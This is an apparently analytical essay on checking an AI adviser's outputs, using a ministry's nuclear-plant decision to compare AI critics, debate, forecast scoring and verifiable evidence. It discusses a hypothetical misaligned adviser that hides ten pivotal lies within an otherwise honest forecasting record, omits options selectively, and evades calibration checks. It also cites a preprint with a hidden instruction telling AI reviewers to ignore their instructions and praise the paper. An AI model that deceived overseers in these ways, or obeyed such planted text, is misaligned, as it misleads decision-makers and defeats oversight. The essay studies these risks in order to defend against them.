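An official who can't find a flaw may still recognise it when somebody points it out. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs. Finding a bug may take days, but a person can quickly confirm it if an AI critic names the line and an input that makes the program fail.

Leike also described how to measure whether a critic helps. Researchers take a real answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each evaluator one version at random, with or without the AI's help, and see who finds the flaw. His team had done this with summaries of texts. People who read a model's critiques found more flaws in AI summaries, human summaries, and summaries that a human had deliberately made flawed. He called the effect fairly subtle, but the talk is from early 2023 and today's models are far more capable,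 so that estimate is probably out of date.

The design has weaknesses, some of which came up in questions during the talk. Flaws that people add on purpose may be easier to find than ones that occur naturally. A critic might also notice that someone altered the text without understanding what is wrong with it. But the unaltered versions show how often a critic persuades people that a sound argument is flawed. This matters to the ministry because a critic that objects to everything will find every flaw without helping people tell sound arguments from flawed ones.

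During the Navier–Stokes dispute, Bastounis and colleagues suspected that one of the paper's results didn't match the Lean code, and asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies. It gave the page of the paper, the lines of code and the reason for the extra derivative. The critique was useful because they could check all of this themselves, so it didn't matter that the same company had produced both ChatGPT and the proof.

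Leike acknowledged that this approach stops working when people can't evaluate the work directly. He didn't know how to tell when to trust an assistant on such tasks, and he worried that the assistant might recognise them and do as it liked.

An argument can also be written to manipulate the AI critic. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with a hidden instruction in one of its figures for any AI reviewer to ignore its instructions and give the paper a good review. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph. A ministry that uses an AI critic should therefore give it only text that a human reader can see, and treat its failure to find a flaw as weak evidence that the argument is sound.

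### Consultancy and debate

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI on hard questions compare two arrangements. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments. An audience member at Leike's talk already used a version of debate, having learned to get two physicists to argue with each other because he often heard physicists say things about quantum gravity that he didn't understand.

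A simple model shows when debate should do better. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. The case for the wrong answer contains a flaw, which the judge recognises with probability r. The case for the right answer is sound, but with probability s the judge thinks she sees a flaw in it.

In consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the adviser argues for, and she accepts its case unless she sees a flaw. She is right with probability

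½(1 − s) + ½r = ½ + (r − s)/2.

In debate, she picks the side whose case seems to have no flaw, and guesses if the two seem equally good or bad. If her two judgements are independent, she is right with probability

r(1 − s) + ½[rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)] = ½ + (r − s)/2.

Debate changes r and s but not the formula. An opponent points out real flaws, which raises r, but an opponent with a weak case also invents flaws, which raises s. Suppose that on her own the judge recognises 40% of real flaws and wrongly sees flaws in 10% of sound arguments. Consultancy, with its single adviser, then gives her 65% accuracy. If debate raises these figures to 80% and 20%, her accuracy rises to 80%. But if the debaters invent flaws so convincingly that she sees flaws in 60% of sound arguments, while r stays at 80%, her accuracy is 60%, which is lower than with consultancy.

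Verified quotations can lower s. The ministry's program for checking quotations could mark every passage that appears word for word in the archive. A debater could then no longer invent a sentence from the inspection report, or deny one that is there. If this reduced the judge's false alarms from 50% to 20%, and she still recognised 80% of real flaws, her accuracy would rise from 65% to 80%. The program would help much less in a dispute over the discount rate, because no passage in the archive settles which rate is right.

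The comparison also depends on how often a single adviser would argue for the wrong answer. A coin toss makes the adviser do so half the time, but a real adviser might be honest in nine cases out of ten. With the same judge, consultancy would then be right 85% of the time, better than the 80% from debate, because debate always assigns someone to argue for the wrong answer. If the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, consultancy would be right only 40% of the time, while debate would still be right 80% of the time. Debate therefore makes the minister's decisions slightly less accurate if her adviser is honest, and much more accurate if it isn't. It protects her only while at least one debater is trying to win for the right answer, which two copies of a misaligned model may not do.

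When an argument survives a debate, the minister knows that the opponent raised no objection that convinced the judge. She still has to trust that the opponent tried hard and that the judge was competent. A nuclear engineer may judge a dispute about cracks well and one about discount rates badly, so the ministry should choose a different judge for each question.

It should also keep the questions narrow. A debater can answer "Does the cost model leave out the storage of spent fuel?" by showing the judge the model. If the question is "Should the plant stay open?", both sides are likely to argue about values, and no judge can confirm which of them is right.

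## Resolvable forecasts

Nobody can confirm today whether electricity demand will pass 60 gigawatts this winter, but in April anyone will be able to look it up. The ministry can therefore check the adviser's forecast without needing an expert reader or an opponent to find its flaws. It writes down the adviser's probability, waits, and compares it with what happened. But the minister usually has to act before the outcome is known, so she has to rely on the adviser's record on earlier questions.

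### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

A resolution rule states what will count as "yes", who decides and when. "Peak demand passes 60 gigawatts before 31 March" leaves some room for dispute, because a grid operator may publish both half-hourly averages and momentary peaks, and revise them later. The ministry should specify in advance exactly which published figure will count, and have someone other than the adviser check it.

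Officials can learn more about the adviser from many answers than from one. If it gave a probability of 80% and demand stayed below 60 gigawatts, it may just have been unlucky. With many answers, officials can check whether the adviser is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts. About 80 of every 100 events that a calibrated adviser rates at 80% should happen.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose demand passes 60 gigawatts in half of all winters. An adviser that says 50% before every winter is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the minister tell one winter from another. Another adviser says 80% before half of the winters and 20% before the rest, and demand passes 60 gigawatts in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. It is equally well calibrated, and it also shows the minister which winters are more likely to have high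 demand.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. The adviser that always says 50% scores 0.25, and the one that separates the winters scores 0.16.

### Why honesty gets the best expected score

Suppose the adviser believes an event has probability q but reports p. Its expected Brier score is

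q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The adviser's report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the ministry used the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of the square, an adviser that believed 20% would get its best expected score by reporting 0%.

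| What the adviser reports | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% (honest) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Under the plain difference, the adviser does best by claiming the event is impossible.

This mistake is easy to make. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced a "Brier Index", defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always guessing 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. A reader pointed out that on a single question the square root cancels the square, leaving the plain difference between forecast and outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the index, acknowledged the error and explained why it doesn't affect the institute's rankings.

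A proper score also gives an adviser a reason to be honest only if the adviser wants a good score. A strategic adviser wants a good score so that the minister will keep listening to it, and it will give up some accuracy when a particular lie is worth more to it.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a leaderboard that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate over many questions. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

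In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI was the first AI to do so. The median member of the public had fallen behind earlier, dropping from second on ForecastBench to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research.

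Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, using its own points rather than the Brier scale. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points per question. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the lead had shrunk to 1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the summer lead at 0.26, which could easily be luck.

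| Contest | Questions | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 63 yes/no | Professionals ahead by 2.51 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 9 multiple-choice | Professionals ahead by 5.02 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 21 numeric | Bots ahead by 3.47 |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | All types | Professionals ahead by 0.26 |

The samples for each question type are too small to conclude much from. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

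On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the Cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead. Luck also greatly affects tournament results. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, over 50 questions, a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

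The ForecastBench comparison also has a weakness, because the superforecasters answered their questions only once, in 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AIs are still being compared with those old forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute that runs ForecastBench concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

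For the minister, a bigger problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question. Dominus (2026) estimates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying that price. ForecastBench's own basic models, which can't search the news, scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. The superforecasters also saw the price. But no market trades on whether weld 7 will pass its next inspection, so her adviser would have no price to start from.

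### Ten lies in a thousand forecasts

Suppose the adviser answers 1,000 questions for the ministry and is honest on 990 of them. On the other ten, which will decide what the minister does, it says 80% where it believes 20%. One might be whether the plant's replacement will open late. Each lie adds (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 to its expected score on that question. Averaged over all 1,000 questions, the cost is

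10 × 0.36 / 1,000 = 0.0036.

This is about the size of the gap between neighbouring entries near the top of ForecastBench. On market questions in August 2026, Dominus put Cassi's system 0.0047 Brier points ahead of the superforecasters. Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the benchmark, gives index scores of 69.3 for first place and 67.7 for fourth in July's overall ranking (*AI reaches human superforecaster range*). That difference is roughly 0.010 Brier points over three places.

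| Source of the difference | Brier points |
|---|---|
| Ten lies in 1,000 questions | 0.0036 |
| One place near the top of ForecastBench, July 2026 | about 0.0034 |
| Cassi's system against superforecasters, market questions | 0.0047 |
| Statistical correction of Metaculus bots' yes/no forecasts | 0.016 |
| About a year of AI progress | 0.017 |

The last figure comes from the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. At that rate, the ten lies reduce the adviser's accuracy about as much as being two or three months out of date would. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes the statistical correction, which adjusts a bot's probabilities for its past overconfidence or underconfidence. An adviser that made this correction could lose four times as much accuracy as the ten lies take away and still move up the ranking.

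Chance would also make the lies hard to detect. If all the adviser's forecasts were honest answers of 20% or 80%, chance alone would typically move its average score over 1,000 questions up or down by about 0.0076. A calibration check would be little better at exposing the lies. Suppose the adviser had honestly rated 200 other events at 80%, and 160 of them happened, along with two of the ten it lied about. Then 162 of the 210 events it rated at 80% would have happened, or 77%, and a gap of that size from 80% is also common by chance.

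A good forecasting record supports relying on the adviser for questions like those it has already answered, provided it has no more reason to lie about the new ones. The record measures ability, but it can't show that the adviser will be honest on a question it recognises as pivotal.

Even an honest forecaster's record on one subject may not predict their accuracy on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In early summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Problems that year.

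The ministry can look for the ten lies by scoring its most important questions separately, as long as it marks them before they resolve. If it asked for an explanation whenever four or fewer of ten events rated at 80% happened, it would catch this adviser 97% of the time and wrongly suspect an honest one less than 1% of the time. But the minister may have acted on all ten forecasts by then, and an adviser that lies only once would probably escape, because even an honest 80% forecast fails one time in five.

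Getting a second forecast before she acts would be safer. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. The ministry could use AI for all 1,000 questions and hire people for the ten that matter. This might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is little compared with the €2 billion of repairs the plant needs. If the human forecast is 20% and the adviser's is 80%, she knows to examine that question more closely. The human forecasters would have to work without her adviser or a closely related model, since many professionals now use AI for their research.

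### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring can fail badly when a forecast is performative, meaning that it affects its own outcome. A forecast of the plant operator's solvency might do this if the operator's lenders read it. Suppose that when the adviser reports probability p of bankruptcy, nervous lenders make the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p.

Only a forecast of 50% is accurate, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser forecasts 0%, the lenders relax and the true probability falls to 20%. If it forecasts 100%, they panic and the true probability rises to 80%. Both of these forecasts have an expected score of 0.20. Lower Brier scores are better, so the adviser scores worse with the accurate forecast than with either extreme, and it can push the operator toward survival or failure for the same expected score.

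The distortion is smaller when readers have less influence. If the true probability is 0.2 + 0.2p, the accurate report is 25%, but the adviser scores best by reporting about 17%, which makes the true probability about 23%. A scoring rule that is proper for ordinary questions therefore still rewards an inaccurate report here, though not an extreme one.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the incentive altogether. After the AI writes a forecast, a lottery determines whether anyone may read it. Perhaps one forecast in twenty is sealed, and only sealed forecasts count towards the AI's score. The AI can't affect the outcome through a forecast nobody reads, so it scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In the first example, it would forecast 20%.

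This method has several drawbacks. The ministry can't use the sealed forecasts, and someone still has to observe what happened in those cases. Each forecast also assumes that nobody reads it, so 20% becomes too low once the lenders see it. Most importantly, the lottery controls only the incentive from the score. A strategic adviser that has other reasons to influence the operator's fate can still lie in every forecast, in case people read the ones that matter.

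The ministry's most practical remedy is to withhold such forecasts from the people who could make them come true, at least until the question resolves. This works for the lenders but not for the minister, whose own decision may change the outcome. Forethought thinks people will have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before self-affecting forecasts become a serious problem. That may be right for most questions, but a few large lenders who trust a forecast could be enough to make one company fail. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that the founder of the forecasting firm Mantic already suspects AI forecasts are having a small effect on financial markets.

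### Demand if the plant closes

The minister most needs conditional forecasts of how likely power cuts are if she closes the plant and if she keeps it open. Only the forecast for the option she chooses will ever resolve.

Suppose the adviser wants the plant to stay open. It believes closure would bring a 10% chance of power cuts, but it reports 70%. If she believes the forecast and keeps the plant open, nobody can score it. The lie adds 0.36 to the adviser's expected score only if she closes the plant anyway, which the lie makes less likely.

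Decision markets have the same difficulty. People bet on what would happen under each option, and the decision-maker picks the option whose prices look best. The market has to cancel bets on the other options, so traders can distort those prices without losing money. In theory, leaving some of the decision to chance solves this. If closure had a 1% chance of being chosen by lottery regardless of the forecasts, and the ministry multiplied the adviser's score by 100 in that case, the lie would again worsen the adviser's score by 0.36 on average.

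No minister would decide by lottery whether to close a nuclear plant, but she could use a lottery for small, reversible decisions, such as which towns first try a scheme that pays households to use less power in the evening. That would test the adviser's conditional forecasts about the towns, but an adviser acting strategically could answer those questions honestly and still lie about the plant.

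A conditional forecast can mislead people even if it's honest and accurate. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if one party wins an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps that party win.

"Demand if the plant closes" has the same flaw. Suppose closing the plant has no effect on demand, but there is a 30% chance of a recession, which would cut peak demand from 62 to 55 gigawatts. A recession would also make the government more eager to avoid spending €2 billion on repairs, so the chance of closure would be 80% in a recession and 20% otherwise. The correct conditional forecasts are still 57.6 gigawatts if the plant closes and 61.3 if it stays open, because closure is more likely in a recession. A minister who read these figures as the effect of closure would think that closing the plant cuts demand by nearly four gigawatts.

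One way round this is to ask separately about each combination of circumstances, such as closure with and without a recession. Astral Codex Ten says at least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is instead testing AIs on a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect. In an earlier test, the institute found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

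The ministry can avoid most of the problem by splitting the question into parts that will resolve whatever the minister decides. The plant supplies electricity, so closing it would affect demand mainly by raising prices. The adviser can forecast national demand, the output of other power stations and the power available from the neighbouring country. Officials can then subtract the plant's output in their own model to calculate the shortfall.

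The effect of higher prices is harder to isolate. The plant sometimes shuts for maintenance, so the adviser could forecast demand for those weeks, and officials could score the forecast. But a factory that tolerates three weeks of high prices might still leave if they lasted three years. Officials would have to treat the adviser's claim about the factory as an argument that someone needs to check, and the adviser's good record on winter demand shouldn't count in the claim's favour.

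### Horizons too long to score

The minister would also like to know whether the plant will run safely for ten more years, but she will probably have left office before that forecast resolves. Forethought expects ground-truth problems in forecasting to be mild in general, except for very long-run forecasts, where the right answer is well defined but hard to get. A forecaster at Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this.

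Researchers can't easily speed this up by testing an AI on past events, because it may already know what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which telling models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes left a 52% gap in Brier scores. Developers could instead train a model only on text written before a certain date, though any later text that slipped in would spoil the test.

The best substitute is to score forecasts on related questions that resolve soon. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people who in 2022 had forecast long-term dangers, such as nuclear war. It used 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. The ministry could ask an adviser how many new cracks inspectors will find next year, or how often the plant will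 shut down unexpectedly. Scoring the answers would help expose an adviser that knows little about the plant, but would reveal much less about a strategic adviser.

Waiting the full ten years wouldn't do much to show which adviser was right either, because serious accidents are rare. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the plant has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance is still 90%.

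Officials can test forecasts for consistency straight away. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and an accident can't be less likely over ten years than over five. A risk of 0.1% every year adds up to about 1% over ten years. If the adviser forecasts 0.1% a year and 5% for the decade, officials can ask which years it forecasts a higher risk for. They should ask for each forecast in a separate session, so that the adviser can't adjust one answer to fit another.

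An adviser can pass all of these tests by lying consistently, for example by halving every risk it reports. The tests still make lying easier to detect, because the adviser has to misreport related questions too. Suppose each of its ten pivotal lies has nine related questions, which it must misreport by the same amount. It would then be lying on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and its average Brier score would worsen by 0.036 instead of 0.0036. That is equivalent to about two years of AI progress, and officials would have a good chance of noticing. This works only if most of the related questions resolve.

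### Who chooses the questions

An adviser that suggests which questions to forecast can mislead the minister through selective disclosure, even if it answers every question honestly. An adviser biased towards keeping the plant open could suggest forecasts of winter demand, gas prices and delays to new wind farms, but leave out the cost of storing spent fuel.

Good questions are hard to write, so the ministry will be tempted to let the adviser write them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that AI systems in Good Judgment's own trials wrote questions that had ambiguous resolution rules or presupposed data that didn't exist, and that no benchmark measures how well AI systems write questions. The Straits Times article, published later in 2026, quotes Mantic's founder as saying that the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions, but this doesn't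 show that they choose the questions a minister needs.

The choice of questions also affects the adviser's record. Suppose it scores 0.20 on hard questions and 0.01 on easy ones, whose outcomes are nearly certain. If half of its questions are easy, its average is 0.105. If nine in ten are easy, its average falls to 0.029, even though it forecasts no better. Easy questions are common even on a serious benchmark. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

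ForecastBench deals with this by subtracting the market's own error on each market question, so a forecaster gains nothing from questions that everyone finds easy. The ministry could likewise subtract the error of a second forecaster who answers the same questions.

The officials should write the main list of questions themselves before consulting the adviser, and invite additions from people who disagree about the plant. The operator will probably want a question about gas prices, and the environmental group will want one about spent fuel. The adviser can suggest more questions on a separate list, as with documents, but those questions shouldn't count towards its score.

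## How much value the restriction forfeits

The forfeited value is the benefit an aligned adviser would have provided through the outputs that the restriction forbids. For example, a minister deciding whether to keep a plant open might have checked quotations, a working cost model and a set of forecasts, but no recommendation, which an aligned adviser could have given her. The size of the loss depends on how much of a recommendation's value remains when it is broken into parts that humans can verify.

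### Taking the recommendation apart

"Keep it open" combines several kinds of judgement, and the restriction affects them very unequally.

| Part of the recommendation | What the minister can still get | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Quoted inspection records | Very little |
| Calculations | A cost model her officials can rerun | The adviser's choice of inputs |
| Short-run forecasts | Probabilities for demand, prices and shutdowns | Some confidence on pivotal questions |
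| Long-run judgements | What would have to be true for each option to be best | The adviser's view of whether it is true |
| Weighing of values | What each set of priorities implies | The adviser's opinion of her priorities |
| Choice of options | A list of options with their costs | Assurance that no better option is missing |

In the cost model, the gain from running the plant for ten more years was €162 million at a 5% discount rate. If a serious accident would cost €50 billion, the extension is worthwhile only if the chance of one over the ten years is below 162/50,000, or about 0.32%, which is roughly 0.03% a year. Officials can check this division in a minute, and it narrows a vague question about the plant's future to whether the long-run risk of an accident is below that threshold.

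But nobody can check the adviser's answer to the narrow question in time. Suppose an aligned adviser has correctly estimated the risk at only 0.01% a year. The expected cost of accidents is then €50 million, and keeping the plant open is worth €112 million more than closing it. If the minister can't use that estimate and closes the plant to be safe, she forfeits the €112 million.

She loses less on questions of values. If she considers an accident twice as bad as its financial cost, the acceptable risk falls to 0.16%. The adviser can do this calculation for any weight she chooses, and choosing the weight is arguably her job anyway. The adviser can also point out inconsistencies, such as her having refused to spend €3 million per life saved on road safety when she is about to spend €30 million per life here. Her officials can confirm both figures.

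The restriction preserves more of the value of new options than one might expect. For example, the adviser might point out that cheaper repairs, costing €900 million, would keep the plant running for five years. On the same assumptions, and before counting accidents, this option is worth about €312 million, nearly twice as much as the ten-year extension. The minister can use this idea without trusting the adviser, because an engineer can examine the repair plan and an official can redo the calculation. However, an adviser that favored the ten-year extension could leave this option out, so she should also ask other people for options.

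Someone also has to put the parts together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that people can combine correct pieces of research into a badly overconfident conclusion if they misjudge how far the pieces depend on each other. Suppose a weld test, the operator's estimate of the welds' lifetime and an engineer's opinion each favour, by 10 to 1, the conclusion that the welds will last. If the three are independent, together they favour it by 1,000 to 1. If the estimate and the opinion both rely entirely on the test, the combined figure is still 10 to 1. Officials can trace where each piece of evidence came from, but they often have to judge how much the pieces overlap.

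### How much people use AI for advice

Usage data give a rough idea of how often the restriction would apply. In 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages into "asking", "doing" (requests to produce something, such as an email) and "expressing". United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% were "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing". The restriction would not apply to most of the "doing" messages, because it covers only tools that people use to form beliefs or make decisions.

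The "asking" share doesn't separate facts from advice, because the automated classifier's instructions, which *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reprints, define asking as "seeking information or advice". The breakdown by topic is more helpful. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, 24% of messages were requests for information, up from 14%, and about 29% were requests for practical guidance. The guidance figure includes tutoring, which made up about 10% of all messages. Without tutoring, about 19% of messages were requests for guidance, such as workout plans and hobby ideas.

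Perhaps a fifth of use is for advice and a quarter is for information. Both figures are uncertain, because a request to draft a report can include a request for advice, and someone who asks whether ice reduces pimples probably wants to know whether to use it.

More recent data are mixed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside work, where asking remains the largest category. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that information-seeking had fallen modestly, people delegated no more tasks than before, and expressing had grown to about a fifth of conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool, so it offers little evidence of how a ministry would use AI.

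The share of use is also a poor guide to the share of value. Suppose the ministry asks its AI 9,900 factual questions a year, and each answer saves 20 minutes of an official's time, worth €20, for a total of €198,000. It also asks for 100 recommendations, one of which concerns the plant. If an honest recommendation raised the minister's chance of choosing the better option from 75% to 85%, and the options differed by €112 million, this one answer would be worth €11.2 million on average. Advice would then make up 1% of the ministry's use but at least 98% of the value.

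Most people would lose little from the restriction, because they can test many recommendations by trying them. Someone can follow a workout plan for a month and stop if it doesn't help. Most of the forfeited value comes from a few large decisions that are hard to reverse, and those are also the decisions where a misaligned adviser could do the most harm.

### Evidence without a verdict

The cleanest way to measure the forfeited value would be to give one group of people an honest AI's evidence, give another group the same evidence plus the AI's recommendation, and compare their decisions. Two experiments on factual questions are fairly close to this design, but everyone in them saw the AI's answer and only the supporting material differed.

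Irons and colleagues' experiment with science articles also shows how many right answers people rejected, again assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What people could consult | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 9% | 26% |
| Three passages | 16% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 2% | 60% |

People who checked answers against three passages rejected about one in six of the right answers. Those who read an AI's explanation accepted nearly all of the right answers and most of the wrong ones. If the AI had always been right and people had behaved the same way, those using the passages would have been about 14 percentage points less accurate than those using the explanation.

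Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests a smaller loss. Showing people sources without an explanation reduced their agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7 points.

These losses of roughly 6 to 14 points are for questions that a source can settle. The loss is probably larger for a decision like the minister's, because complete and accurate evidence can still leave her unsure what to do. On the other hand, she can spend weeks on her decision, whereas the participants answered in under a minute.

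Her officials' time is a small part of the cost. An engineer might need two hours for the quotations, two officials a week each for the cost model, and two engineers three days each for the arguments. At €80 an hour, these 130 hours cost about €10,000. Hiring human forecasters for ten pivotal questions might add €100,000. The total is about 1% of the €11.2 million an honest recommendation would be worth in the example, so nearly all of the loss comes from going without that recommendation.

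For smaller decisions, checking can easily cost more than it is worth. Someone choosing an electricity tariff that would save her €60 a year won't spend three hours testing a calculation. A grid controller with ten minutes to prevent a blackout can't wait for an engineer to read the argument. In both cases, the restriction in effect forbids outputs that look checkable. (Training models to write arguments people can follow may also cost some accuracy.)

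### The case that almost everything is lost

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that if an AI is smarter than people in whatever field they use it for, no output they can check would be powerful enough to save the world. The essay is on the website of MIRI, an institute that studies AI alignment.

Such an AI considers possibilities that people never would, so they can't check them all to confirm that it chose well. Its outputs also act on a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell from inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. Finally, if people couldn't have made a plan themselves, the plan must rely on something they didn't know, so they can't work out everything it will do. Yudkowsky argues that if they could predict all its effects, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

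He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part of a correct drawing and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

Yudkowsky uses "powerful enough" to mean able to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and he calls such a use of AI pivotal. He expects competing developers to catch up within months or years, so he thinks a safe but weak use of AI would just leave someone else to cause the disaster. He applies this to AI for epistemics, writing that deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate "will be cool" but wouldn't stop a rival lab from destroying the world six months later.

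The argument is strong against anyone who hopes to predict all the effects of a superhuman plan, but people can often check enough of a plan to benefit from it. The minister didn't think of the five-year option, but she could check its costs once someone proposed it. OpenAI's formally verified proofs are a more impressive example, since mathematicians can rely on a theorem that none of them had managed to prove.

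Yudkowsky could fairly reply that neither example is a plan for acting in a complicated world. A theorem doesn't do anything by itself, and the repair plan uses engineering that people already understand. The person from the thirteenth century could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air, but such a test doesn't help if the first failure kills everyone. The argument is therefore most convincing for actions that are hard to understand and impossible to undo. Keeping an old reactor running is a milder case, because engineers understand reactors well but nobody can undo an accident.

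Even if he is right about pivotal outputs, other outputs may still be valuable. Good energy policy might matter little if an AI is about to kill everyone, but this only shows that checkable advice isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe. How much it helps depends on why a catastrophe would happen. If Finnveden is right that most of the risk comes from people who underestimate the danger, evidence they can check could reduce that risk considerably. Such evidence would help much less if the main problem is developers who understand the danger and race anyway.

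### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim that humans couldn't verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. If he is right, people could benefit from an AI's research even when they couldn't have done it themselves.

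He also rejects the search for a single pivotal act, since aligned AI systems could make several partial reductions in risk. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow. He expects AI to become useful for alignment research, by suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

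This describes the restriction's purpose better. A demonstration that a model deceives its users, for instance, is valuable mainly because other researchers can repeat it. But Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and his claim about research is a generalisation from experience. OpenAI's manuscripts give that claim mixed support, because Lean made some of the proofs easy to verify but experts struggled to read some of the manuscripts.

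Christiano also accepts that many harmful actions have no consequences people would recognise for years, and that by then the world may have become too complex for them to judge whether the results are good. This difficulty matters more for the plant. His claim that research is easy to check gives the minister little reason to trust a long-run judgement about the plant, because she has to act before she sees the results.

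### Questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle

Joe Carlsmith's division of research by how people evaluate it helps to show where Christiano's optimism applies. In some fields, people can watch a number improve, such as the error rate of a model that predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they need more judgement, but they can keep correcting their views using experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, they have neither kind of help, so they think, argue and come to a view without then learning whether it was right.

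His examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. The classification depends on the available tests, not on how much deep thinking the work needed. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments.

The minister's decision includes all of these. She can score forecasts of electricity demand, and engineers can test how fast a crack grows in a piece of the same steel. But it is a conceptual question whether it is right to accept a small risk to people living near the plant so that others pay less for electricity. What the country's energy system should look like in thirty years is also largely a conceptual question.

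Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual work, because they have disagreed about it so widely and for so long. But he adds that people may only need to recognise work as good as that of the best human experts, without knowing whether it is true. Philosophers often agree that an argument is original or an objection forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusion. That may be enough for training an AI philosopher, but a minister deciding whether to keep a reactor running needs to know whether the conclusion is true.

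He also explains why a convincing case is weaker evidence when it comes from a capable adviser. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one that good. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would prove very little. The minister can test her adviser by asking it, in a separate session, for the best case that the risk is too high. If that case is just as convincing as the case that the risk is acceptable, she has learned little except that the adviser argues well.

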